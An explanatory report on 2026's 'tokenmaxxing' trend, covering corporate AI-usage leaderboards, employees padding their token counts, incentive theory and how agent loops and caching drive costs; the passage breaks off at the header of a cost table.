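# Tokenmaxxing and the returns on company AI spending in 2026

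## What tokenmaxxing was and what Fortune reported

Tokenmaxxing means using as many AI tokens as possible, or rewarding employees for doing so, as if use were itself an achievement. It spread through large technology companies in early 2026. By summer, some of them had dropped their rankings of heavy users or capped each employee's spending, and executives and journalists were asking what the money had bought.

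A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word memo is roughly 2,000 tokens. AI companies measure and bill use in tokens. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write tokens, and customers pay for both. The model provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Some customers pay by the token. Others buy licences for their staff, typically with a usage limit that rises with the price (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, Associated Press).

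AI agents are a major reason for companies' large AI bills in 2026. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Someone who asks a chatbot a question pays for one answer. An agent fixing a software bug may read a dozen files, change three of them, run the tests, read the error messages and start again. Whoever runs the agent pays for the text the model reads and writes at every step, even when the agent is working unsupervised.

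Fernholz, a guest on a public radio programme, explained the loose reasoning behind the idea that using more tokens must be better in WBUR's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026). Coding tools write software in tokens and employers want more software, so the keenest engineers set out to use the most tokens. But token use, Fernholz said, is only "perceived as an analog for productivity". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both encouraged that perception. Huang said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 was not using $250,000 of tokens, and in May Altman said he was excited to see what "tokenmaxxing startups" would build. Neither was neutral, since Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and OpenAI sells the tokens.

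The main events, in order:

- 2025: Shopify, the e-commerce company, ranks staff by AI use on a leaderboard, which it later swaps for a plain usage dashboard, according to DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*.
- January 2026: Microsoft has an internal dashboard of its heaviest token users, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter.
- March 20: The New York Times reports on tokenmaxxing; Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites from it one employee's bill of over $150,000 a month.
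- April 6: The Information reports that Meta employees are competing for "Token Legend" status, as the newsletter Generative AI for Curious People notes.
- April 16: Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce burning tokens on purpose to hit usage targets.
- May 28: Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* carries the story of an unnamed company's $500 million monthly bill.
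- Late May: The Financial Times reports that Amazon has scrapped its AI leaderboard.
- Early June: Uber caps each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month.
- Mid-July: George Sivulka, who runs an AI start-up, publishes the essay behind Fortune's article.
- July 24: Fortune publishes the article.
- July 28: The Associated Press calls tokenmaxxing a fading fad.
- August 7: Fortune quotes Uber's technology chief on the end of the "so-called tokenmaxxing era".
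- August 11: Wallstreetcn's *UBS Corporate Survey* (2026) reports that companies are now calculating returns but have not cut their AI budgets.
- August 23: The Star's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026) describes a new field, "tokenomics", for measuring the return on AI spending.
- November 23: Fortune's article is still online with its claim that Amazon disclosed a $500 million loss.

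### Fortune's article and its two sources

Fortune's business editor made the harshest version of the complaint. In *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that companies had rushed to deploy agents without building any way to manage them, and had ended up with the opposite of the cheap labour they had hoped for.

The article relies mostly on two sources. One is the essay by Sivulka, founder and chief executive of Hebbia, which sells AI software to businesses. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published it in its newsletter. The other is a set of notes by analysts at the bank UBS from a private event for AI firms in Menlo Park, California. The executives UBS quotes are anonymous. The Information's *On the Ground at UBS’ Private AI, Software and Internet Conference* (2026), a broadcast of July 15, is about the same event.

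Sivulka claims that AI has reversed the economics of automation: "for the first time in history, humans are cheaper than software." He attributes this to management rather than to weak models. He says companies gave every employee, including the worst ones, what amounts to an unlimited staff of agents, though by his estimate only one employee in 100 knows how to give an AI the context it needs. An agent with a vague brief produces something wrong, detects a problem, and calls itself again to correct it. It can repeat this many times because the brief never described the finished work. Sivulka calls this looping, or "spending tokens on spending tokens". Webull's *Marc Andreessen Says 'Humans Are Cheaper Than Software' in the AI Era* reports that he compared loops to "meetings about meetings" and tokenmaxxing to throwing bodies at a problem.

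He models his remedy on the railroads. By his account, American track mileage grew about 120-fold in a decade without a matching system of coordination, until a fatal collision in Massachusetts in 1841 forced the industry to invent defined roles, reporting lines and hierarchies. He wants the equivalent for AI agents, with clear briefs and tests, which engineers call "evals", to check whether a system delivers what its owner wanted. He argues that management turns bad tokens into good ones and that good tokens are cheaper than people once a company works at scale, so he does not ask companies to use less AI.

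Sivulka also claimed that "80% of tokens today do nothing." Lichtenberg gives no method for the figure, including no sample of companies, no period, and no rule for deciding which tokens did nothing. If an agent tries two wrong repairs before finding the right one, whether the tokens used on the failures count as waste depends on the definition. Sivulka offers the figure as a comparison with employees, after claiming that 80% of them also do nothing and tying that claim to Elon Musk's 80% staff cut at X. *Wasted tokens are the new headcount bloat* (2026), a16z's promotion of the essay, puts the waste at 90% and the useful share at 10%, half of what Sivulka's figure implies. The discrepancy suggests that nobody had measured the waste, so the 80% is probably best read as Sivulka's impression that most tokens are wasted.

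a16z's publicity contains more informative numbers. In a July 14 post passed on by the X account AI Will (2026), a16z put the cost of an agent at about $80 an hour for the median firm, roughly in line with a software engineer, with extremes of $4 and $7,000 depending on how the firm manages it. If that is right, humans and software cost about the same at a typical company. Humans can still be "cheaper on average", because a few extreme cases can greatly raise the mean. Ninety-nine agents at $80 an hour and one at $7,000 average about $149. The slogan may therefore describe a small number of terrible deployments, which would support Sivulka's point about management much more than a general verdict that the money bought nothing.

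He has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because customers have more reason to keep buying if the fault lies in the instructions rather than the model. Hebbia's clients include the investment firms BlackRock and KKR and the US Air Force, and a16z's podcast episode *Reasoning Models Are Remaking Professional Services* (February 2025) presented Hebbia's customers as already saving significant time and effort. The account of looping may still be right, since someone who installs agents in large companies sees many failures first-hand, and a seller of AI gains little by announcing that most of its use is waste. But it is one vendor's testimony, and Marc Andreessen's public repetition of the "cheaper than software" line isn't independent support, since he co-founded the firm that published the essay.

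Lichtenberg used UBS as a second source for Sivulka's thesis that agents were failing on an industrial scale, writing that nearly every executive at the Menlo Park event privately confirmed it. But the executives quoted in the article talk about price, and none reports agents looping or producing wrong work. One said that the firm had no token budgets of its own but that every conversation with a customer was about them. Another described sending the parts of a task to different models, and a third said the firm kept frontier models, the most capable and usually most expensive ones, for its core work.

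UBS's own analysts seem to have drawn a milder conclusion, though the evidence is second-hand. The website of CoinEx, a cryptocurrency exchange, summarized an earlier UBS survey. According to that summary, the bank regarded the worry about token costs as normal cost management, and almost all the companies surveyed said their AI adoption was accelerating.

### From $20,000 to $1 million

The article's best-known figure also comes from the UBS notes. An executive at an unnamed AI firm said that the firm's spending on Anthropic "was $20k in December and we're about to cross $1m in July". Both amounts appear to be monthly bills.

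The firm's monthly spending rose 50-fold, from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. Over seven months, that is average growth of about 75% a month (the seventh root of 50 is about 1.75), so spending doubled roughly every five and a half weeks. At a constant growth rate, the firm would have spent about $107,000 in March and $327,000 in May, but the executive gave only the two end points, so the actual path could have been quite different. At July's level, the firm was on course to spend about $12 million a year.

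That is a startling rise, but it started from very little. A bill of $20,000 a month could come from a handful of people trying out a tool, so almost any serious adoption would look like a huge increase. The figure also covers only Anthropic, so if the firm moved work there from a competitor, its total AI spending grew by less than 50-fold. The article does not give the firm's headcount, its revenue or what its staff made with the tokens, and without at least one of these a reader cannot tell whether the $1 million was well spent.

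Lichtenberg introduces the number as support for Sivulka's claim that people did not know how to use tokens efficiently. In the quoted remarks, the executive does not say that or call the returns poor. The next remark in the article is "we're not throttling back, we don't want people to stop using it". But the firm was adding alerts for heavy monthly use and planned limits that would keep general and administrative staff off frontier models, so somebody there thought part of the use was not worth the price.

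The decision to keep spending should count for a little, since managers who continue after their bill grows 50-fold presumably believe they are getting something for the money. But they may also be afraid of falling behind, or not have checked, and these were people in the AI business, who are more likely than most people to think well of AI. The case also fits poorly with Sivulka's claim in the same article that tokenmaxxing spending exploded and then collapsed within a month, because this firm's bill was still climbing in the month he published.

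### The $500 million bill

According to Lichtenberg, tokenmaxxing ended when Amazon "famously disclosed a $500 million loss" that out-of-control agents had run up in one month while achieving little. No one has identified such a disclosure by Amazon, and the story has a different origin.

The $500 million figure goes back to a single sentence in Axios on May 28. An AI consultant told the outlet that a client had run up a bill of that size in one month after failing to limit employees' use of their Claude licences. The story names neither the consultant nor the client. The bill came from the missing limit rather than from rogue agents. Axios didn't report what the client got for the money, and the full $500 million was a loss only if the tokens were worth nothing.

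The link to Amazon came from users of X who speculated that it was the client. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery company accidentally blew $500 million on Claude AI* mentioned their speculation in a parenthesis, in a passage about Amazon employees who had reportedly inflated their token use to meet internal targets. A day after the Axios story, Boing Boing's *A company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month* (2026) repeated the guess and added that the company "remains unnamed". In mid-June, Landymore still referred to "one unfortunate company". By July 24, Fortune was presenting the guess as a disclosure by Amazon itself.

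The guess that it was Amazon was plausible, since Amazon is among the few companies large enough and its leaderboard was in the news that same week. But a reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware story pointed out that Amazon hardly needs an outside consultant to look into its AI spending. That objection seems fair, though it is far from proof.

The $500 million figure is hard to judge. Landymore cites research by Ramp, a corporate card company, that put the heaviest-spending businesses at around $7,500 per employee per month. A company would need about 67,000 employees spending at that rate to run up a $500 million bill in a month. A giant company with no spending caps could perhaps do so. But the only evidence that one did is an anonymous consultant's remark about an anonymous client, and consultants who help companies control AI costs benefit from frightening stories about those costs.

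No known report has since confirmed that Amazon was the client. Six days after the Fortune article, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reported from Amazon's internal metrics that one failed job on Claude had cost the company $1.8 million. The bill in the Axios story is about 280 times as large. In response to coverage of its overruns, Amazon said that it was experimenting and learning, and that isolated examples did not show how its teams normally use AI, according to TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude*.

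### Ford's engineers

Lichtenberg wrote in the same sentence as the Amazon claim that Ford had "actually hired back" a force of veteran engineers, known inside the company as graybeards, to work alongside its AI. Fortune's own reporting from a month earlier supports the core of this claim. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Ford had taken on 350 of them to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew. Stan (2026) had a blunter headline, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*.

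Only some of the 350 people were "hired back". The group included former employees and people from Ford's suppliers, and GoAuto, an Australian motoring publication, wrote that Ford had "brought back, hired or promoted" them, so some already worked at Ford.

The larger problem is that the episode appears to have nothing to do with tokenmaxxing. Ford did the hiring over three years, so it began around 2023, well before companies were ranking staff by token use. The hiring was meant to improve the quality of Ford's cars. Recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and in 2025 it set a record for the most recalls by any carmaker in a year. The AI that Rogelberg describes in most detail is a vision system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line, with more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants. Ford's statements don't mention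 token bills, coding agents or employees chasing a usage target.

Ford didn't present the hiring as a retreat from AI either. A representative told Rogelberg that AI was very important to the quality gains when the company paired it with deep technical expertise. Ford was still using the cameras when it rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality.

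## How token use became a target for employees

The best-documented cases of employees chasing a usage target come from Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon. According to Meta and Amazon, ordinary employees built the rankings of token use at those two companies. Some employees at all four companies acted as if token use counted in performance reviews, though whether it did is disputed at Meta and unclear at the other three.

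### Rankings, minimums and weekly goals

One Meta employee built a leaderboard on the company intranet and called it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Cache Wizard" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). The Pragmatic Engineer reports that employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. (The Decoder's *Meta shifts from tokenmaxxing to token managing* gives 73.7 trillion, perhaps for a different period.) The lower total averages about 700 million tokens per employee, and the top user's 281 billion was roughly 400 times that. Nobody types or reads that much, so nearly all of it must have come from agents.

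Meta's management was pushing in the same direction. In 2025 Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company overhauled its reviews to offer the highest performers bonuses of 200% or more, according to Munis. It is less clear whether individual token counts affected those reviews. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙玥), citing The Information, reported that Meta's performance system tracked token use among hundreds of metrics. The conference talk *Software Engineering + AI* (Orosz and swyx, 2026) reported that Meta managers had told Orosz usage was one input to evaluations, alongside impact.

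About two dozen employees sued Meta in July. They argue that its May layoffs broke antidiscrimination law, and that heavy AI use was associated with labels such as "AI Native" and "AI First". Some had been on medical or family leave, when they could not accumulate any usage. Meta denies the allegations, and a spokesman told WIRED that it never used such labels to evaluate performance. Token counts were probably a minor factor in some managers' judgments, and employees had grounds to suspect this.

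Microsoft meant its dashboard of heavy token users to encourage experimentation, but some of the people near the top were unexpected. The Pragmatic Engineer found "distinguished" engineers, one of the most senior grades, in the company's top five, although people at that level had generally written little code. Vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings made the top ten and top twenty. Agents may have let senior people build things again, or these people may have left agents running during meetings; token counts alone can't show which. Before Meta's policy took full effect, Abdullahi wrote in *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* that Microsoft and Google had not formally tied AI use to their performance reviews.

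Salesforce set the target itself. Engineers had a widget on their Macs, updated every 15 minutes, that showed their own spending next to a minimum of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, both AI coding tools. The Pragmatic Engineer treats these as monthly amounts. A second tool let anyone look up any colleague's spending. Salesforce also had monthly ceilings of $250 and $170, but an engineer could pass them by pressing a button, and by mid-April some engineering groups had dropped them. The two minimums add up to about $2,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the $250,000 that Jensen Huang wanted a well-paid engineer to use. An engineer who wasted all of it would therefore cost the company little in tokens, though the working time spent wasting it could easily cost more.

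Salesforce's engineering blog describes how the company measures each user's token volume and maps which product groups are active or inactive. The company later had a leaderboard with badges. In 404 Media's *Salesforce's internal AI leaderboard has teams competing for little trophies*, an employee said the company had said little about what it expected, but that staff knew AI usage "already is or will soon be tied to performance ratings". This is one employee's belief, and Salesforce may never have had such a policy.

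Amazon's goal was for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A developer could presumably meet that goal with a prompt or two a week, so it gave nobody much reason to use large numbers of tokens. Employees had more reason to do so because of KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored them individually on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding platform. The heaviest users could earn internal badges known as PhoneTool awards, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson called KiroRank an informal tracker built by a group of employees, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) reported. It may have begun that way, but Amazon officially announced the leaderboard's closure, so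 by the end it seems to have been at least semi-official.

Amazon told employees that their token use would not count in performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching anyway, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, another employee admitted cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. If that account is right, the promise about reviews did not protect that employee, because managers can apply pressure outside reviews.

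OpenAI also has a leaderboard. Its heaviest user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March, Munis reported, a daily rate about three times that of Meta's top user. CIO's *Tokenmaxxing: When AI adoption metrics go bad* named two companies outside the technology industry, JPMorgan and Disney, among those reported to have leaderboards.

### How employees inflated their numbers

The most detailed account of inflating token use, reported by The Pragmatic Engineer, comes from a software engineer at Microsoft who was fairly new to the company and worried about keeping the job. The engineer wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to climb the leaderboard. The engineer asked an AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, which was ten times slower and used far more tokens. The engineer also had AI prototype a feature they had no intention of working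 on, prompted it a few more times and threw the result away. They also gave agents work that would have been much faster by hand, and then watched them fail.

At Salesforce, developers asked Claude or Cursor to build products unrelated to their jobs. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. This makes sense for each developer, but when everyone does it, the average keeps rising. If everyone aims 5% above the previous month's average, spending grows by about 80% in a year, even if nobody needs more tokens for work.

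Meta engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that many colleagues were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One mentioned outages that seemed to be caused by careless AI-written code. Some Amazon employees said colleagues were automating unnecessary activity with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that connect to workplace software, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026).

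All of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and nobody knows how common the behaviour was. The Pragmatic Engineer spoke to a few engineers at Meta, and its Microsoft and Salesforce accounts come mainly from one engineer at each. Several of the Amazon accounts are about what colleagues did. People annoyed with their employer are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Even a few dozen such accounts would be a tiny sample from companies that employ hundreds of thousands of people.

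But some interviewees admitted to wasteful use of their own, which people rarely invent. Executives at Amazon and Meta also later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, which they would be unlikely to do if nobody had been doing it. Meta should be able to estimate how much use was wasteful, because its employees can read the prompts behind one another's agent sessions. The company could draw a random sample of sessions and count how many served any purpose. None of these reports includes such a count.

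### Goodhart's law and the unmeasured task

Roytburg connects the Amazon episode to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the general version.

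The law applies to tokens because a reward changes why people use them. Before anyone rewards token use, the people who use many tokens are mostly those who have found useful work for an agent, so a high count is a fair sign of serious use. A reward gives everyone else a reason to raise their counts, and the easiest way is to run an agent on tasks that don't need doing. A high count could then reflect either serious use or needless use. The Pragmatic Engineer compares this to when companies judged programmers by lines of code, which anyone can pad with boilerplate.

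Goodhart's law predicts that the measure will become unreliable, but it doesn't explain why useful work should suffer. The standard explanation comes from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They model an employee who divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Rewarding a measured task draws more effort to it and makes time spent on anything else relatively less attractive. In one of their examples, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary with no performance rewards, even when the measurement is perfectly accurate.

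In an example with invented numbers, an engineer works 40 hours a week. An hour of useful work with an agent uses 2 million tokens, and an hour of padding (prompting for things nobody wants) uses 10 million. With no reward for token use, the engineer does 40 hours of useful work. Some of those hours are worth more to the engineer than others because the work is interesting or brings praise. The least valuable hour is worth $20 to the engineer, the next $22, the next $24, and so on.

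Now the company rewards tokens at $5 per million. At the real companies the reward was status, or not attracting a manager's attention, but this example uses money because it is easier to count. Swapping a useful hour for a padded one adds 8 million tokens, worth $40 to the engineer. The engineer swaps the ten useful hours that are worth less than that. Weekly token use doubles, from 80 million to 160 million, and useful work falls by a quarter, but a manager who looks only at the dashboard sees adoption doubling.

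With the same numbers, the company can still gain from the reward if the engineer had not been using agents well. Suppose chasing tokens teaches the engineer to use them better, so that every useful hour produces 50% more. Thirty useful hours now yield what 45 used to, which is more than the original 40, so the company gains despite the padding, leaving aside the cost of tokens and rewards. It breaks even if output per useful hour rises by one third. But once the engineer has learned, the reward only pays for padding, because without it the engineer would go back to 40 useful hours, now worth 60 of the old ones. So a reward for tokens may make sense for a short time, among people who have barely tried the tools, and become harmful once they know how to use them.

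Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task contains both cases. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, it is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here α is the reward per unit of the measured result, and B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other more tiring. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator is positive, so noise and dislike of risk can shrink the reward but not change its sign.

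Burning tokens has no value in itself, so B₁ is about zero and the sign of the best reward depends on C₁₂. If token use and useful work compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is negative, so the company should charge employees for tokens. If using AI makes the useful work easier, C₁₂ is negative and the company should reward token use. Supporters and critics of tokenmaxxing could both accept this model and still disagree about the sign of C₁₂, which probably differs between a programmer who has never opened Claude Code and one who runs six agents all day.

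Rankings give employees a reason not to help each other that a simple payment per token does not. Helping a colleague is also an unmeasured task, and on a leaderboard the colleague may then overtake the helper. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has heard of developers keeping their best prompts and methods to themselves to beat their co-workers. This works against the best justification for the scheme, which is that it spreads knowledge of the tools.

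### The case for pushing people

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's scheme did not sound healthy. But he made a good case for having some scheme, saying that people are rigid in how they work and that most will not try anything new without an incentive. IBM's guide *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026) likewise gives experimentation and the automation of everyday tasks as the usual aims.

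Learning to use an agent takes hours that produce nothing at first, so an employee with a deadline has good reason to put it off. The employer would benefit from the skill for years and therefore wants to subsidize the learning. Token use is one of the few signs of that learning that a company can observe across tens of thousands of employees at once.

Huang's case was more about scale. His figure of $250,000 in tokens for an engineer paid $500,000 came from a thought experiment on the All-In podcast in March. He said he would "go ape" if such an engineer used only $5,000 in a year (Buntz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*), and compared that engineer to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil instead of design software (The Decoder, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed*). Days earlier he had talked of giving engineers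 a token budget worth about half their base pay to amplify them tenfold.

The comparison with design software is a fair argument for making sure that engineers have the tools and know how to use them. It is a weaker argument for a spending figure, because a sensible company judges a chip designer by the chips and would be pleased if the software cost less. Alarm at anyone who uses less than the $250,000 allowance turns it into a quota. Munis noted that Huang did not explain why the right share was half. At that level, an engineer costs 50% more and needs to produce roughly 50% more to justify it, which is demanding but far below Huang's tenfold figure.

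Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, came closer to offering evidence when he said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of the engineer's salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". He called this easy money and said, "Keep doing it. No limit." By his figures, the company pays twice as much for the engineer and gets five to ten times the output, so each dollar buys two and a half to five times what it did before.

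Bosworth based his claim on his best engineer, who probably picks problems well and notices quickly when an agent has gone wrong. A weaker colleague told to spend the same amount would lack those skills. Munis and Roytburg both quote the claim, but neither says how Bosworth measured productivity. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that one excellent engineer used a great many tokens well, not that rewarding token use would make anyone else work like him. Bosworth seems to have recognized this, because he warned staff in an April memo that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use was no measure of impact, according to 龙玥.

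The companies also had reasons to push AI use that had little to do with their engineers' output. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all invested heavily in AI, and a rise in Anthropic's valuation made up nearly half of Amazon's profit in a recent earnings report, as Roytburg notes. Their executives may find it awkward if employees ignore the technology. This makes the executives' confidence in AI weaker evidence that it is useful, though it doesn't make the push a mistake.

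A long-serving Meta engineer had another theory, that the leaderboard was meant to produce training data for Meta's next coding model. The engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that a leaderboard was bound to increase AI use, which would create more records of real people working with coding agents, and believed this was the aim "even if no one said it out loud". This is only a guess, but Meta does want such data. It has had engineers write coding tasks to train its own assistant, and it ran a project, now paused, that recorded employees' keystrokes for AI training. However, the theory fits badly with Meta's account that one employee built the leaderboard independently, and records of people asking for throwaway prototypes would make rather poor training data.

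Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, said in July that tokenmaxxing was "directionally correct" but that some companies had got carried away. He said they should rank engineers by output instead (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). But companies count tokens largely because nobody has a good measure of an engineer's output.

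### What Shopify did differently

Shopify's 2025 leaderboard, the earliest that The Pragmatic Engineer knows of, openly celebrated the heaviest users. Shopify differed in that Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, checked in with the top spenders to find out why they had spent, say, $1,000 in a month on Cursor. Someone who had spent the money on throwaway prototypes would have had to explain that to him in person. In terms of Holmström and Milgrom's model, Shopify was also measuring some of the second task, by having a knowledgeable person look at it.

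Thawar later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because he did not want people competing for the top spot. Each person's token spend remained visible there and on their internal profile, and the company added automatic cut-offs for sudden spikes. He also found it more useful to look at who had the highest cost per token than who had the largest total bill. The developers with a high cost per token turned out to be doing in-depth work that others could learn from. This measure would presumably become unreliable too if Shopify gave prizes for it, since anyone can switch to a more expensive model.

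The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that Shopify's approach worked. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the evidence is mostly Thawar's description of his own programme, without figures for what the heavy users produced. Timing probably helped too, because in 2025 the tools were worse and many developers were still only experimenting. The example above suggests that a push is most likely to work at that stage. Meta and Amazon were still running leaderboards in spring 2026, when the tools were better and a running agent could use far more tokens. Thawar's check-ins would also be hard to copy at a company with 85,000 employees, although reviewing the top 250 would not be.

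### The leaderboards come down

Claudeonomics went offline in April, two days after The Information wrote about it. According to a message on the page, the reason was a leak of its data. Meta told Munis that the employee took it down without the company asking, but The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media. Meta kept a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers, without the titles.

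Amazon withdrew KiroRank in late May, saying the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use the tools. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, largely agreed, telling staff that the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but had created extra costs. He asked them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon replaced it with a measure called "normalized deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. Engineers can still game this measure, for example by splitting their work into smaller releases, but they have to release code to do so.

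Microsoft followed later. As it introduced budget limits, it told engineers that it was not optimizing for tokenmaxxing, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

Meta changed its performance reviews on September 1. Two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that Meta would not judge their impact by token counts or AI adoption dashboards. Managers are to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems, according to 龙玥. WIRED reported, citing three employees who had received it, that new guidance for the wider staff drops "usage of AI" as a criterion and says results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta's spokesman presented this as how reviews had always worked. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats it as the end of an incentive system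 that had lasted nearly a year. That seems closer to the truth, since Meta had to delete the criterion from its guidance.

According to the same memo, AI agents already assist with 93% of Meta's code changes, so a reward for adoption had little left to achieve among its engineers. Removing the reward has not clearly reduced use. Around the same time, Meta was encouraging staff, but not requiring them, to test Hatch, an agent that browses the web and operates other applications on its own. Employees told WIRED that their token consumption was still surging, because Hatch uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding assistants even when nobody is trying to raise their token count. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* pointed out the conflict between telling employees to use fewer tokens and giving them a tool that uses more.

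## How an AI agent turns one request into a large bill

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot mainly because it sends the model the same text again and again. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so at each step the agent has to resend everything relevant to the task: the standing instructions, the user's request, the files opened so far and the result of every earlier command. This text, called the context, grows as the agent works.

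### The loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model the request along with its instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies with a short command, perhaps to open a file. The harness runs it, adds the command and the file to the context, and sends the whole context back. The model reads all of it and replies with a command to open a second file. This repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of a command.

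*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gives the input tokens for a run of T steps as a sum:

input tokens = Σ |Q, A₁, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁|, for t = 1 to T

Q is the original task, each A is something the model wrote, each O is what a tool returned, and the bars around a term mean its length in tokens. The first tool result, O₁, counts again at every later step, so a long file opened early costs more than the same file opened near the end.

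If the context starts at S tokens and grows by g tokens a step, a run of T steps sends T·S + g·T(T−1)/2 input tokens. A 50-step run that starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step sends 3.45 million input tokens, 1 million from the first term and 2.45 million from the second. The context at the last step is only 118,000 tokens, so the agent has sent each token 29 times on average. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the total to 11.9 million, almost three and a half times as many, because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

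These numbers are realistic. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published records of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for their own work. In steps where the context grew, it grew by about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. The median Claude Code step re-sent 126,000 tokens of earlier context, added 857 new ones and produced 252 tokens of output.

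Production data show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a sample of one week's use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in June 2026. The sample covered 3.2 million users in the United States and 761 million model calls. A typical call sent 68,000 tokens and got 247 back. Only 13% of the calls came directly from a user's message, and the agents made the rest on their own.

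### Prices and caching

Providers charge much less for context they have already processed. Processing text produces intermediate results that a provider can store, and if the next call begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads those results instead of computing them again. This is caching, and the reused text is cached input. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, write the cost of a run on Anthropic's models as:

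cost = (N_new·p_in + N_write·1.25·p_in + N_read·0.1·p_in + N_out·p_out) / 1,000,000

The N terms are token counts for new input that isn't cached, input the provider stores in the cache, input it reads from the cache, and output. The prices p_in and p_out are in dollars per million tokens. Storing a token costs 25% more than ordinary input, and each later read costs a tenth of the ordinary input price. OpenAI didn't charge separately for storing tokens on the models in Zhu and colleagues' price list.

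According to that list, which dates from June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens for input and $15 for output. Suppose the model itself writes 400 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, and tools return the rest. Without caching, the 50-step run costs $10.35 for input and $0.30 for output, or $10.65. With caching that works perfectly, it costs $1.74:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
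|---|---|---|---|
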